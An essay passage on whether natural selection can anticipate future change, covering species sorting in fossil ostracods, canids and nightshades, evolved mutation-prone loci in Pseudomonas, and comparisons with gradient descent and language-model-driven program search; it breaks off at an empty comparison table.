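Ostracods are tiny crustaceans with a hinged shell. In the group called cytheroids, males have a longer shell than females because it has to hold a muscular sperm pump and very large copulatory organs. Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation between investment in sexual traits and valve sexual dimorphism*, say these organs can take up a third of the body. The shells fossilise well, so palaeontologists can tell the sexes apart in long-extinct species and estimate how much the males invested in reproduction.

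Martins, Puckett and colleagues did this in *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods* (2018) for 93 species that lived in what is now Mississippi between about 84 and 66 million years ago. A species can be missing from a layer of rock because it had died out or because no one has found it there. Ecologists have the same problem when they fail to recapture a marked animal, and the team used their statistical method to jointly estimate the chance that a species had disappeared and the chance that it had been overlooked.

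Of 576 models with different assumptions about what affects extinction, only 20 had appreciable support, and in 19 of these extinction depended on the difference between the sexes. The predicted extinction rate was 0.64 per million years for species with the highest male investment and 0.06 for those with the lowest, or average species lifespans of 1.6 and 15.5 million years. The models accounted for how widespread each species was and for its family. Fossils from Alabama, several hundred kilometres away, gave similar results.

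A tenfold difference is very large, although it compares the two extremes. The cause is uncertain. Males that put more into sperm have less left for survival, females may evolve defences that use up resources, and the effective population size falls if a few males father most of the young. Some theories predict the reverse, because competition for mates could help remove harmful mutations, and laboratory experiments have supported both sides. Large sperm pumps probably helped individual males, since they take a lot of resources to grow and it is hard to see why else they would have evolved. This is also an inference, because no one can measure the mating success of Cretaceous ostracods.

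### Dogs that lived on meat

The family of dogs and wolves arose in North America about 40 million years ago and split into three subfamilies, two of which are extinct. Both extinct subfamilies started with small animals that ate a mixed diet and later produced large hypercarnivores, animals whose diet is more than 70% meat.

Each step towards larger size and a more specialised meat diet probably helped the animals that took it. Alroy (1998), in *Cope's Rule and the Dynamics of Body Mass Evolution*, found that new species of North American mammals were on average 9.1% heavier than older species in the same genus. At that rate, weight would more than double after ten successive species. A predator heavier than about 20 kilograms cannot get enough energy from small prey, so it has to hunt large animals. Van Valkenburgh suggests in *Iterative evolution of hypercarnivory in canids* that competition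 for food within a species, perhaps even between littermates, favoured teeth that slice meat quickly. Such teeth evolve partly through the loss of grinding surfaces, which lineages rarely regain.

In *Cope's Rule, Hypercarnivory, and Extinction in North American Canids*, Van Valkenburgh, Wang and Damuth (2004) reported that as the two extinct canid subfamilies evolved larger bodies and more carnivorous diets, their species lasted for less time. They concluded that selection for individual success had led to the failure of the whole group. Later studies by members of the same research group have made this a less clear example of a short-sighted trait.

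Balisi, Casey and Van Valkenburgh (2018), in *Dietary specialization is linked to reduced species durations*, noted that the earlier study had found no statistically significant correlation between meat-eating and how long a species lasted. They examined 107 extinct species, about twice as many as before, and found that the species that ate the most meat and those that ate the least both tended to be short-lived. Specialisation of either kind therefore seems to matter more than meat-eating itself.

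Balisi and Van Valkenburgh (2020), in *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades*, compared canid species that survived with those that died out at 17 points in time. Large hypercarnivores were significantly more likely to die out at only one of these points, about 11,000 years ago, when the dire wolf disappeared and people were already in North America. At other times their extinction rate was similar to that of all other canids, perhaps partly because that group includes the short-lived species that ate little meat. The test could also miss a modest difference, because it divides 132 species among so many comparisons.

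The two subfamilies still declined after their large meat specialists appeared. But these are only two cases, and cats, bear-dogs and other predators competed with canids for much of this time. The dogs are therefore weaker evidence than the ostracods, even though it is easier to see how their trait could have trapped them.

### Plants that fertilise themselves

Many flowers have both male and female parts but reject their own pollen, which biologists call self-incompatibility. Plants often lose this ability, and selection would favour the loss because self-fertilisation can pass on more genes. For each seed it bears, a plant that cannot fertilise itself passes on one set of genes through that seed and, on average, one through pollen that reaches another plant. A plant that fertilises its own seeds passes on two sets through each seed and can still pass on one through pollen, for a total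 of three instead of two, a 50% advantage. Inbred seeds often do worse, but if they survive w times as well as others, self-fertilisation is still favoured whenever 2w + 1 > 2, or w > 1/2. A plant that can fertilise itself also doesn't need a partner or an insect to reproduce.

Goldberg, Kohn and colleagues (2010), in *Species selection maintains self-incompatibility*, studied the nightshade family, which includes tomatoes and potatoes. Some of these plants are self-compatible, meaning they can fertilise themselves, and others are self-incompatible. The researchers used a family tree of living species and a model to estimate how often each kind splits into new species, dies out, or changes into the other kind. Self-incompatible lineages diversified faster, meaning that the rate at which they formed new species exceeded their extinction rate by a wider margin. *The Tree of Sex consortium*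 (2025) summarises the result as self-compatible plants forming new species at a higher rate, but having a much higher extinction rate that more than cancels this out. *How rapidly do self‐compatible populations evolve selfing?* (2020) reports higher extinction rates in self-compatible lineages in at least four plant families.

A family tree of living species contains no extinct ones, so these extinction rates are inferred indirectly. Suppose one group forms new species at a rate of 0.1 per million years and loses none, while another forms them at 0.5 and loses them at 0.4. Both grow at a net rate of 0.1, and the older parts of their trees look alike. The second tree has more young branches, because some recent species that will go extinct have not yet done so, and the extinction estimate depends on this excess. It also depends on the assumption that the rates stayed constant. If they could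 change freely over time, many histories of speciation and extinction would fit the same tree equally well.

In models of this kind, a trait can also appear to have an effect that is really due to something else the same branches share. Zenil-Ferguson, Burleigh and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction among ploidy, breeding system and lineage diversification*, tested this by fitting 29 models to the nightshades, including some that allowed for an unmeasured factor. The best model included both self-incompatibility and an unmeasured factor, so the original result survived, but self-fertilisation does not fully explain the differences in diversification.

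Biologists also do not know why these plants would die out faster. One hypothesis is that inbreeding weakens selection against harmful mutations, which then build up. According to *The Interaction between Selection, Demography and Selfing*, work on the fungus *Neurospora* strongly supports this. *Evolutionary Consequences of Repeated Loss of Distyly in Linum* (2026) notes that in plants, variation within species fits the hypothesis, while comparisons between species give mixed support. The simulations in *Polygenic selection to a changing optimum under self–fertilisation* (2024) suggest that the harm may take a long time to appear. After conditions changed, the populations that ended up fittest tended to be those that self-fertilised the most, although harmful mutations could still endanger them later.

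### Specialists that escape

If specialised traits often help in the short term but harm a lineage later, specialists should be evolutionary dead ends, found mostly on young branches that rarely give rise to other lineages. Colles, Liow and Prinzing (2009), in *Are specialists at risk under environmental change?*, found that the evidence for this depends on the method. Most studies of recent declines and many studies of fossils indicate that specialists are at greater risk. Studies of family trees indicate that specialists are not trapped in specialisation, since some have given rise to generalists.

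The bamboo lemurs of Madagascar may be an example. *Coevolution of Cyanogenic Bamboos and Bamboo Lemurs on Madagascar* concludes that a lineage restricted to a single, extremely poisonous bamboo gave rise to lemurs with a broader diet, which then spread into swamps and coastal forests. By contrast, *Evolution of habitat preference in 243 species of Bent‐toed geckos* found that lineages moved from general to specialised habitats more often than the reverse. This shows the more common direction of change, but not that specialists die out sooner.

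Fossils and trees of living species have opposite biases. A specialist that lived in a few places leaves few fossils, so it will seem to appear later and vanish earlier than it did. A tree of living species omits specialists that died out without descendants but includes those that escaped. The ostracod study handles the fossil bias better than most, because it estimates the chance of overlooking a species and allows for how widespread each one was.

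### How sorting among species works

If a trait makes species die out sooner, it will become rarer among species even if selection favours it within each of them. This is called species selection, or sorting among species. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that it explains why so many nightshades remain self-incompatible, although individual plants can gain by fertilising themselves.

A simple model shows what this requires. Let d be the difference between the growth rates of self-incompatible and self-fertilising lineages, and let q be the rate at which self-incompatible lineages lose the trait. If they never regain it and the rates stay constant, the share of species that are self-incompatible settles at

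1 − q/d

as long as q is less than d. For example, if d is 0.10 per million years and q is 0.06, the share is 40%, close to the actual figure for outcrossing species in the nightshade family. If lineages lose the trait faster than d, it eventually disappears.

The same model shows why sorting among species rarely preserves a trait that harms the individuals that have it. Like the Frodo gene, such a trait usually disappears within each species too quickly. If it reduces its carriers' reproductive success by 1% and there is one generation a year, a species would lose it within about a thousand years, while its benefit would take millions of years to appear. *Group selection update* quotes Richard Dawkins's description of the old theory that the world fills up with self-sacrificing groups. In most cases, that theory fails because of this difference in speed. Self-incompatibility is different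 because lineages lose it slowly. A mutation that allows self-fertilisation has to arise first, and it spreads only where inbreeding does little enough harm.

Even when it works, sorting among species is very slow. The most and least extinction-prone ostracods differ in extinction rate by 0.58 per million years. If both kinds formed new species equally fast, the safer kind would need about eight million years to go from 1% of species to half. An allele with a 3% advantage makes the same rise within a population in about 155 generations. If a generation takes a year, selection within the population is about 50,000 times faster.

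There are also far fewer species than individuals. Among 93 species, as in the ostracod study, chance can easily outweigh a moderate difference in risk, just as drift outweighs weak selection in a small population. And species differ in many ways, so a harmful trait can survive because the species that have it are also widespread.

In the meantime, selection within species can bring back traits that species sorting removes. The last member of the first dog subfamily to go extinct was a large meat specialist that died out about 15 million years ago. The second subfamily then evolved its own large meat specialists. By the time it disappeared about two million years ago, the third subfamily, which includes wolves, was also evolving in that direction. This pattern complicates the suggestion in a Discover magazine article that species selection explains why mammals have not all become enormous.

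Selection within lineages can also reduce a risky trait before sorting has had much effect. In *Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods*, Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2020) found that high male investment became less common across the end-Cretaceous extinction. Most of this shift came from changes within surviving genera rather than from the loss of genera with high investment.

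Sorting among species can act against a trait that helps now but does harm later only after some species have gone extinct because of it. It can leave behind traits that look like precautions. For example, a plant that rejects its own pollen has a harder time making seeds now, but its descendants stay varied. Nothing foresaw that benefit. Many lineages have lost the trait, and they have gone extinct more often than those that kept it.

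## How selection can come to anticipate recurring change

Sorting among species is slow because species rarely die out. A lineage of bacteria can disappear within days and leave room for another, so selection among lineages can act much more often. Woods and colleagues saw a line of *E. coli* with better prospects overtake a fitter one, but only once. If lineages met the same challenge repeatedly, and only those that adapted in time survived, the survivors might get steadily better at adapting to it. Evolvability, a lineage's capacity to generate adaptive variation, would then have evolved itself. This possibility is the most serious challenge to the claim that selection cannot prepare a population for the future.

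### Bacteria that had to keep changing back

*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) describes a three-year test of this idea with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In a still tube of broth, the bacterium can take two forms. Builders produce large amounts of cellulose and form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen, while non-builders make no cellulose. Each form creates conditions that favour the other. The mat gives non-builders somewhere to grow, and non-builders use up the oxygen in the liquid, which favours any cell that can form a mat at the surface.

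Each lineage started with builders from a single colony. After six days, the experimenters spread a diluted sample on a plate and looked for colonies of non-builders. If they found any, they used one colony to start a fresh tube. Three days later they looked for builders, and so on. Since every tube started from one colony, the other form had to arise by a new mutation each time.

If a lineage did not produce the required form in time, the experimenters replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage. The experiment had four metapopulations, each founded by a different strain and made up of eight lineages that competed in this way.

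Selection therefore favoured the cells that multiplied fastest within each tube and, among tubes, the lineages whose cells could readily mutate into the other form.

One metapopulation died out when all its lineages failed at the 48th switch, and a second attempt also failed. In two others, a lineage lost a DNA repair gene, which raised mutation rates across the genome about 300-fold in one case and 350-fold in the other. Descendants of these lineages soon took over.

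The fourth metapopulation made 80 switches. The share of lineages that died at each switch fell from 26% to 10%, although the general mutation rate did not rise. That drop raises a lineage's chance of surviving ten switches in a row from about 5% to about 35%.

A lineage that survives 90% of switches instead of 74% has an advantage of about 22% per switch. The advantage had to be large because, by the usual rule of thumb for drift, selection among only eight lineages can hardly act on differences smaller than about one in eight.

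### A seven-letter repeat

Barnett and colleagues sequenced 482 clones from the fourth metapopulation and traced 548 mutational events in 84 genes. Most of these, 394, affected genes that regulate cyclic-di-GMP, a signalling molecule that turns on cellulose production. Another 67 affected the cellulose machinery itself. Breaking that machinery quickly made a lineage a non-builder, but it often led to extinction because the lineage could not become a builder again.

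Over time, a gene called *pflu0185* became the main target, accounting for 306 of the 520 successful switches. Its protein breaks down cyclic-di-GMP. The cell is a non-builder when the gene works, but becomes a builder when the gene is broken and cyclic-di-GMP accumulates.

In 186 of the 306 cases, the cell had gained or lost copies of a seven-letter sequence, GGTGCCC, near the start of the gene. Cells read the protein-coding part of a gene three letters at a time, so seven extra letters shift every later group of three and ruin the protein. The gene works again once the number of extra letters is a multiple of three.

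| Extra copies of the sequence | Extra letters | Gene | Form of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | works | non-builder |
| 1 | 7 | broken | builder |
| 2 | 14 | broken | builder |
| 3 | 21 | works | non-builder |

The first extra copy arises because the original gene contains the letters GGTGCCCGGTG, in which GGTG occurs twice. DNA strands sometimes separate briefly during copying. If they rejoin out of line, with one GGTG in the other's place, the cell copies the letters in between a second time. The new strand then has two copies of GGTGCCC. Biologists call this slipped-strand mispairing. Each added copy makes further slips more likely because it gives the strands more ways to misalign. A slip can add or remove copies.

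Barnett and colleagues measured how often the gene slipped by attaching an antibiotic-resistance gene that works only after a slip. The last common ancestor of the final lineages, which lived at switch 41, had no extra copy but already slipped three times as often as the original strain. One extra copy raised the rate a further 150-fold. With five extra copies, the rate was more than 10,000 times that of the original strain.

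A gene broken in this way is easy to repair. Lineages that became builders through the first duplication had about five times the odds of surviving the next switch as lineages that had switched by any other mutation. That would raise a 75% chance of survival, for example, to about 94%. Among the lineages with the duplication, 86 repaired the gene through the repeat by losing the extra copy and three by gaining two more.

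### Why the steps did not have to wait for their reward

The slip rate had tripled before the final lineages had any extra copy. By switch 41, their ancestors had accumulated 24 mutations in or just in front of *pflu0185*, and each had caused a switch. Some turned cells into builders by weakening the enzyme or reducing its production. Often the next switch left this damage in place. A mutation in front of the gene made the cell transcribe it more, producing more of the RNA copies used to build the protein. The extra enzyme made up for its weakness, and the cell became a non-builder again.

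After many rounds of this, the cells transcribed the gene 30 times as much as the original strain did. Heavy transcription makes DNA more likely to mutate, and slippage was more frequent in the strains that transcribed *pflu0185* more. When the experimenters put their test gene elsewhere in the genome, they found no significant increase in mutation, so the effect was local.

Selection usually fails to keep a mutation that will be useful only later. These 24 mutations gave their carriers an immediate advantage, because each produced the form that suited the tube. Other mutations could have produced the same form, but they differed in how easily the cell could change back, and lineages that changed back less easily were more likely to die out.

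The Frodo gene is a much harder case because selection within the population removes it, whereas in the *Pseudomonas* experiment, selection among lineages mostly acted on mutations that selection among cells already favoured.

Fast switching may have another benefit within a tube. During the six-day phase, 21% of the switches that used the repeat came with a second mutation, compared with 6% of other switches. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cells that switch early have time to adapt in other ways. Two of these extra mutations together raised the fitness of builders by about 40%.

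### A fatal shortcut

In the main experiment, every lineage that gained many copies of the repeat later went back to one. Barnett and colleagues thought extreme mutation rates were unnecessary because the tubes held so many cells for so long. So they started 32 new lineages from a builder with one extra copy, cut the population size 30-fold and required a switch every 24 hours.

Most lineages passed the first test, usually by losing the extra copy. Every lineage that lost it failed the next day, because a single copy slips too rarely to produce a builder in 24 hours. The lineages that lasted descended from those that had gained copies instead. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had as many as 16.

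Most lineages lost the copy they were about to need, because losing it solved their immediate problem, and they died as a result. A lineage with foresight would have kept the copy. The improvement came from these deaths and from the multiplication of the few lineages that had happened to mutate the other way.

### The same trick in disease-causing bacteria

Many disease-causing bacteria have similar mutation-prone sites, which biologists call contingency loci. *Simple sequence repeats in Haemophilus influenzae* (Power, Sweetman and colleagues, 2009) describes four-letter repeats that switch structures on the cell's surface on and off. If an immune system learns to recognise one of these structures, it can kill most of the bacteria that display that structure, but a few cells will already have switched it off. Ten independent switches give 1,024 combinations, so a population may contain cells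 suited to a mix of threats that its ancestors never met.

A genome-wide mutator can also produce the right variant quickly, but it damages other genes too. *Shaping microbiology for 75 years* explains that such mutators spread along with the useful mutations they produce, then lose their ability to compete and colonise new environments as harmful mutations build up. A contingency locus confines the risk to a gene where change is often useful. According to *Mathematical and Live Meningococcal Models for Simple Sequence Repeat Dynamics*, genes that a cell needs to survive tend not to contain simple sequence repeats.

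It is less clear that contingency loci evolved to cause disease. *In-silico prediction and deep-DNA sequencing validation indicate phase variation* found more repeats than expected in every strain of *Neisseria meningitidis* it analysed, but two harmless strains had about as many. This is evidence against a special link with virulence, but selection among lineages could still explain the repeats, because harmless bacteria that live in people also have to survive the human immune system.

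Biologists had known about contingency loci for decades and had inferred their history from living strains. In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, one evolved under observation. This happened in only one of four metapopulations, so we cannot estimate from the experiment how often to expect this outcome.

### How often conditions have to change

A simple model shows why timing matters. Suppose a fraction *m* of a lineage's cells switches form each generation, and cells in the wrong form die. After T generations in constant conditions, the lineage is (1 − *m*)^T times the size it would have reached without switching. When conditions change, only the fraction *m* that has just switched survives. Apart from ordinary growth, the lineage has then multiplied by

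m(1 − m)^T,

which is highest when *m* = 1/(T + 1). The best switching rate therefore matches the rate at which conditions change.

Whether a fast-switching lineage with *m* = 1% outgrows a slow one with *m* = 0.01% depends on how long conditions last. If they change after 100 generations, the slow lineage is 2.7 times as large as the fast one just before the change, but the fast one is 37 times as large as the slow one just after it. If the change comes after 1,000 generations, the slow lineage is about 21,000 times as large before it and still 210 times as large afterwards. In a small population, the fast lineage would probably have died out before then.

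Until conditions change, selection favours the slow lineage equally in both cases.

Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, studied timing with digital organisms. Their populations held up to 22,500 self-copying programs, each 100 instructions long. Each of two environments gave programs more processing time for performing certain logical tasks and penalised the tasks that the other rewarded.

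The researchers let the programs evolve for about 30,000 generations, with 20 populations under each pattern of change. They then took the most common program from each population and made every possible change to one or two of its instructions, which produced more than three million variants in all. They counted how many variants were perfectly suited to the environment the original program was not adapted to.

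| Pattern of change | Median number of variants suited to the other environment |
|---|---|
| Always the same environment | 1 |
| Random rewards, changing about every 30 generations | 16 |
| Alternating about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Alternating about every 30 generations | 45,800 |

The same two environments had to keep returning; random changes had almost no effect. Alternating them every three generations was less effective than every 30, probably because a useful mutation has too little time to spread before conditions change back.

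In this study, competition within each population determined which lineages survived, without anyone removing failed lineages or copying successful ones. Selection for evolvability therefore does not require the strict protocol of the *Pseudomonas* experiment. But Kumawat and colleagues still set the schedule and made the two sets of tasks conflict, which prevented a single all-purpose program from winning. The programs also could not reproduce sexually or sense their surroundings, whereas an animal that can grow thicker fur in cold weather has less need of a mutation that thickens it.

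The researchers then gave the evolved programs 127 tasks that neither environment had rewarded. Programs that had evolved with a fixed mutation rate did about equally well whatever their history. The tens of thousands of useful variants near some of these programs helped only with returning to an environment their ancestors had known.

Mutation rates did affect how many new tasks the programs mastered. In a separate set of populations, the mutation rate could evolve too. Descendants of programs from the environment that alternated every 30 generations later mastered a median of about 42 new tasks, compared with 30 for descendants of the original program. When the researchers gave these evolved mutation rates to the programs from the fixed-rate populations, differences in the number of new tasks mastered appeared among their descendants too.

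Alternation clearly stopped mutation rates from collapsing, but the populations had not converged on a single best rate. Under alternation, populations that started with a rate of 0.001 ended near 0.0009, while those that started at 0.0001 ended near 0.0002. In a constant environment, the rate fell to less than a hundredth of its starting value in populations that started at 0.001, and to about a sixth in those that started at 0.0001. Kumawat and colleagues conclude that selection can optimise mutation rates when conditions fluctuate, which is a stronger claim than these data support.

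### Evolution as learning from past environments

Some biologists describe these results as a form of learning. Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that the comparison is more than a metaphor. A learning system makes many small adjustments in response to past successes and failures, and these adjustments shape its later behaviour. In their view, evolution can do the same, and this may explain how evolvability evolves.

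Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested the comparison by simulating networks of genes that switch one another on and off as an organism develops. If the current environment favours two traits together, a mutation that makes the gene for one reinforce the gene for the other is useful immediately, because it corrects development when either trait goes wrong. Over many generations, the connections between genes come to record which traits selection favoured together.

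The simulated organisms resembled insects with four parts, such as wings and antennae, each in one of two forms. Kouvaris and colleagues chose a family of eight body patterns and selected for only three of them, switching from one to another at regular intervals. They then started development from random states to see which patterns the evolved networks tended to produce.

When the target changed every two generations, the networks settled on one compromise that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every four million generations, they learned only the first. When it changed every 40,000 generations, they produced all three and, less often, three of the other five members of the family, but no switching rate produced all eight.

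At a similar switching rate, the networks at first became better at producing both the three familiar patterns and the untried ones. Later, they kept improving on the familiar patterns but became worse at producing the untried ones. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting, where a system learns the details of its examples so closely that it fails on new ones.

The remedy also came from machine learning. Kouvaris and colleagues made each connection slightly reduce an organism's fitness. The networks then produced all eight patterns, including the five that selection had never favoured. With few connections, a network could not store whole bodies, but it could store their parts and combine them freely. If each connection reduced fitness too much, the networks learned nothing.

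Like the mutations in *pflu0185*, losing a connection had an immediate benefit, because the organism then took fewer resources to build. The ability to produce new patterns was a side effect. Wagner (2022) suggests more generally that evolvability can arise through direct selection for something else. An experiment that Li and colleagues describe fits this view. Strong selection on a yellow fluorescent protein produced variants that folded more reliably, and these evolved a new colour faster when the experimenters selected for one.

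The simulations also show that change can recur without repeating the past exactly, if it combines the same parts in new ways. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, had found the same with simulated logic circuits and RNA molecules, which adapted quickly to new goals made of familiar subgoals. But in both studies the researchers designed the future to share parts with the past, so the simulations cannot show how often this happens in nature.

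Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025) have since argued, in *Evolution by natural induction*, that a network whose connections give way slightly under stress can learn without any natural selection. If this happens in organisms, it would be another source of adaptation, but it would not give selection foresight.

### Whether "foresight" is the right word

The Max Planck Society, whose institute ran the *Pseudomonas* experiment, announced it under the title *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) and wrote that the results challenge the view that evolution lacks foresight. Barnett and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, where they call natural selection a blind process and write only that living things can appear to have foresight. Kouvaris and colleagues make a similar point about learning systems, which do not see into the future but can make useful predictions from past experience.

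One could object that human foresight also depends on the past. A farmer stores grain because winter has come every year so far, and the mutation-prone site is likewise prepared for the next switch because there have been dozens before it. On this view, selection among lineages has a crude kind of foresight that differs from the farmer's only in degree.

This is partly true, but the difference is large. The farmer can prepare for a drought that has never happened before after hearing about it, whereas selection cannot respond to a danger until it has killed some lineages and spared others. The farmer can also stop storing grain after moving to the tropics. If the experimenters had stopped alternating the two forms, bacteria with the repeat would have kept producing useless mutants until selection or chance removed the repeat, because it reflects only what happened to their ancestors.

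Selection can make a lineage look prepared when the same kind of challenge keeps returning and failing lineages die soon enough for others to replace them. It also helps if the necessary mutations are useful for some other reason in the meantime. In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, the researchers imposed both the alternation and the deaths. They call their regime "contrived" and think such strict conditions are probably rare in nature.

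They make a plausible exception for disease-causing bacteria. Each new infection starts from a few cells, the host's immune system attacks them in much the same ways each time, and lineages that cannot vary their surface die out. Many of these bacteria have contingency loci, which supports the exception. It is harder to see how the same process could prepare a species for a rare disaster, such as an ice age or an asteroid impact.

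### Adaptations that preserve a species

Yudkowsky claims that nobody has found a complex adaptation that makes sense only as a way of preserving a species, and that the mathematics seems to make one virtually impossible. The mutation-prone site looks at first like a counterexample, because it keeps lineages alive, took dozens of mutations to build, and provides its main advantage only when conditions change.

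The experiment does not refute the claim as Yudkowsky states it. The site preserved lineages of nearly identical cells, each of which passed through a single colony at every switch. When such a lineage survives, so does the version of the gene that saved it, whereas a gene that saves a species also saves its competing versions. The mutations that built the site also helped the cells in which they arose, so preserving the lineage is not the only possible explanation for them. The site is also simple compared with an eye, consisting of a repeat and a strong promoter.

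The experiment does weaken the argument from mathematics. That argument is strongest when a trait puts its carriers at a disadvantage, as the Frodo gene does. When several mutations are about equally good for the individual, selection between individuals does much less to oppose the ones that help the lineage, so the deaths of lineages can determine which mutations last. In this way, small advantages to individuals can accumulate into a trait that mainly helps the lineage survive.

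Whether this could happen in animals depends partly on sexual reproduction. Recombination soon separates a gene that raises the mutation rate throughout the genome from the useful mutations it causes, but a repeat inside the gene it alters stays with the resulting change. However, a well-mixed sexual population has no separate lineages that can die out and be replaced by others. The population would have to live in small groups that often died out, with survivors from elsewhere founding new ones.

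## What natural selection shows about other optimisers

Natural selection prepares a lineage for recurring change only after many unprepared lineages have died out. Engineers have built search procedures that extract far more information from each attempt, and a person can reject a plan without trying it. Whether a fact about natural selection also holds for these optimisers depends on how they generate changes and how they select which to keep.

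### Following the slope

Developers train nearly all modern AI systems by gradient descent. A neural network is a large formula with millions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The developers choose a loss, which measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples, such as how poorly it predicts the next word of a text. A computer works out how much the loss would change if each parameter were slightly larger, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

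new value = old value − (step size × slope of the loss).

It repeats this with fresh examples many thousands of times.

Selection does something similar on average. Suppose mutations make a bird's beak 1 mm longer or shorter equally often. Birds with the longer beak leave 1.02 offspring on average, and birds with the shorter one leave 0.98. The average beak in the next generation is then 0.02 mm longer. If beak length had twice the effect on the number of offspring, the change would be twice as large. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* states the general result that, under a few assumptions, the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness.

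The two processes differ greatly in efficiency. Changing all the parameters of a billion-parameter network slightly at random makes it worse half the time. When such a change helps, it typically helps about 30,000 times less than an equally large step along the gradient, because the relative benefit of a random change shrinks with the square root of the number of parameters. A computer can find the slope for every parameter with about as much computation as running the network a few times, whereas testing each parameter separately would take a billion runs.

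Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare natural selection with gradient descent in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They estimate that selection on our ancestors yielded only a handful of bits of information per generation, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Weissman and Barton's limit implies a similar scale, since fixing about ten useful alleles per generation in a sexual population would yield about 20 bits if each allele specifies one of four DNA letters. A single step of gradient descent adjusts every parameter. Many of these adjustments are noise, but the gap is so large that the noise hardly affects the comparison.

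Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that natural selection has one advantage over gradient descent. Selection can change how genes build an organism, while gradient descent only sets the numbers in a design that engineers have fixed.

Gradient descent can also improve several interdependent parts at once. Suppose a network's output is the product of two parameters, a and b, and the right answer is 1. The loss is (1 − ab)², and its slopes are

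−2b(1 − ab) for a, and −2a(1 − ab) for b.

Like Yudkowsky's allele B, each parameter is useful only to the extent that the other is present. If both start at zero, both slopes are zero and neither parameter changes. But if both start at 0.01, each makes the other more useful, and with a step size of 0.1 their product passes 0.9 after 30 steps. Neither has to wait for a mutation or for the other to spread through a population.

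Gradient descent also lacks foresight. Each step depends on the slope of the loss at the network's current parameters, so a much better set of parameters on the far side of a ridge has no effect. The loss sometimes rises for a while because each batch of examples gives a slightly different slope. Like genetic drift, these rises occur whether or not anything better lies beyond them.

Like selection, though, training can act on results accumulated over a long period. Selection depends on an animal's reproduction over its whole life. In reinforcement learning, a network may play a whole game before it receives a score, and training then makes the moves that led to a win more likely. The network can therefore learn to give up a piece early for a later advantage, but nothing that happens after the game ends affects the update.

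### Mutations from a language model

In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer programs. A person supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. AlphaEvolve gives a large language model earlier programs from its database, and the model writes a modified version. If the new program works and scores well enough, it joins the database. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system balances high scores against variety in features such as a program's length and complexity. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the language model does not change during the search. Any progress is therefore stored in the database.

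Unlike biological mutations, a language model's changes to code are more likely to occur when they would be useful. The model can write a new function and the line that calls it in the same edit, although either would be useless alone. Blind mutation would have to produce one without any benefit before it produced the other.

In a comment under *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky wrote that genetic algorithms, which mutate designs blindly, were adequate for programs of a few dozen lines but hopeless for anything larger. That limit does not apply when a language model proposes the changes. AlphaEvolve, which works this way, can evolve entire codebases, according to *The Little Scientist* (2026).

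The rule for keeping programs can be very simple if the proposed changes are good. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a system that stores only the best program so far, rather than a population, and asks a language model for one change at a time. For $28, it broke ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known ways of packing circles.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about how much foresight such proposals contain. The study examined 121 runs of four systems on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run had 100 rounds, but the best program at the end was typically only six edits away from the starting program in mathematics and four in programming. Most of the other rounds went into dead-end branches. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings,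 although changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines added during the search exactly matched lines the system had deleted earlier.

The language models in these runs proposed better changes than chance would, but they did not follow a steady plan. A programmer who remembered why a line was deleted would probably restore it less often than the models did.

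Pelleriti and colleagues also rescored programming solutions on hidden tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its visible score had risen.

Newer systems learn more from each attempt. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) let a language model run experiments on a program before submitting it for scoring. On two design tasks, this system found better programs than an otherwise identical one that could not experiment, and it matched that system's final quality with far fewer scored attempts. The two used comparable resources overall, since experiments also take computing time. A search that reasons from earlier results also has to work partly in sequence, whereas blind search can test thousands of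 mutants at once.

### Designing for parts that do not exist yet

Yudkowsky's programmer, who can write a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, has several abilities that natural selection lacks. The programmer can shape one part to fit another that is not yet written, and can also change many parts together, learn from a single test and work out where a problem lies.

Suppose a programmer is replacing a shopping website's database. For a week, the new version does not run, and any automatic test would score it zero. A hill-climber would discard it on the first day. The programmer keeps going because he or she predicts what the finished version will do.

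That prediction is difficult and can be wrong. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* points out that selection and machine training use actual consequences, while a planner has to model them. A child who wanted to maximise reproduction would have to work out how a stubbed toe might affect the number of grandchildren they had many years later. Selection required no such calculation, because ancestors who felt pain and avoided injury left more descendants. Prediction also gets harder the further ahead a planner looks, and in chaotic systems no amount of computing power removes the limit on how far ahead it can predict.

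Comparing the two by bits alone is therefore misleading. In the comments under that essay, one reader generously puts human evolution at 75 bits per generation and argues that a programmer exceeds this with every line of code. Another replies that the programmer has not tested those choices the way selection tests a brain, by whether it works in a complicated world. The reply is fair, but selection is still slow.

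The four procedures compare as follows.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent | Evolutionary search with a language model | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
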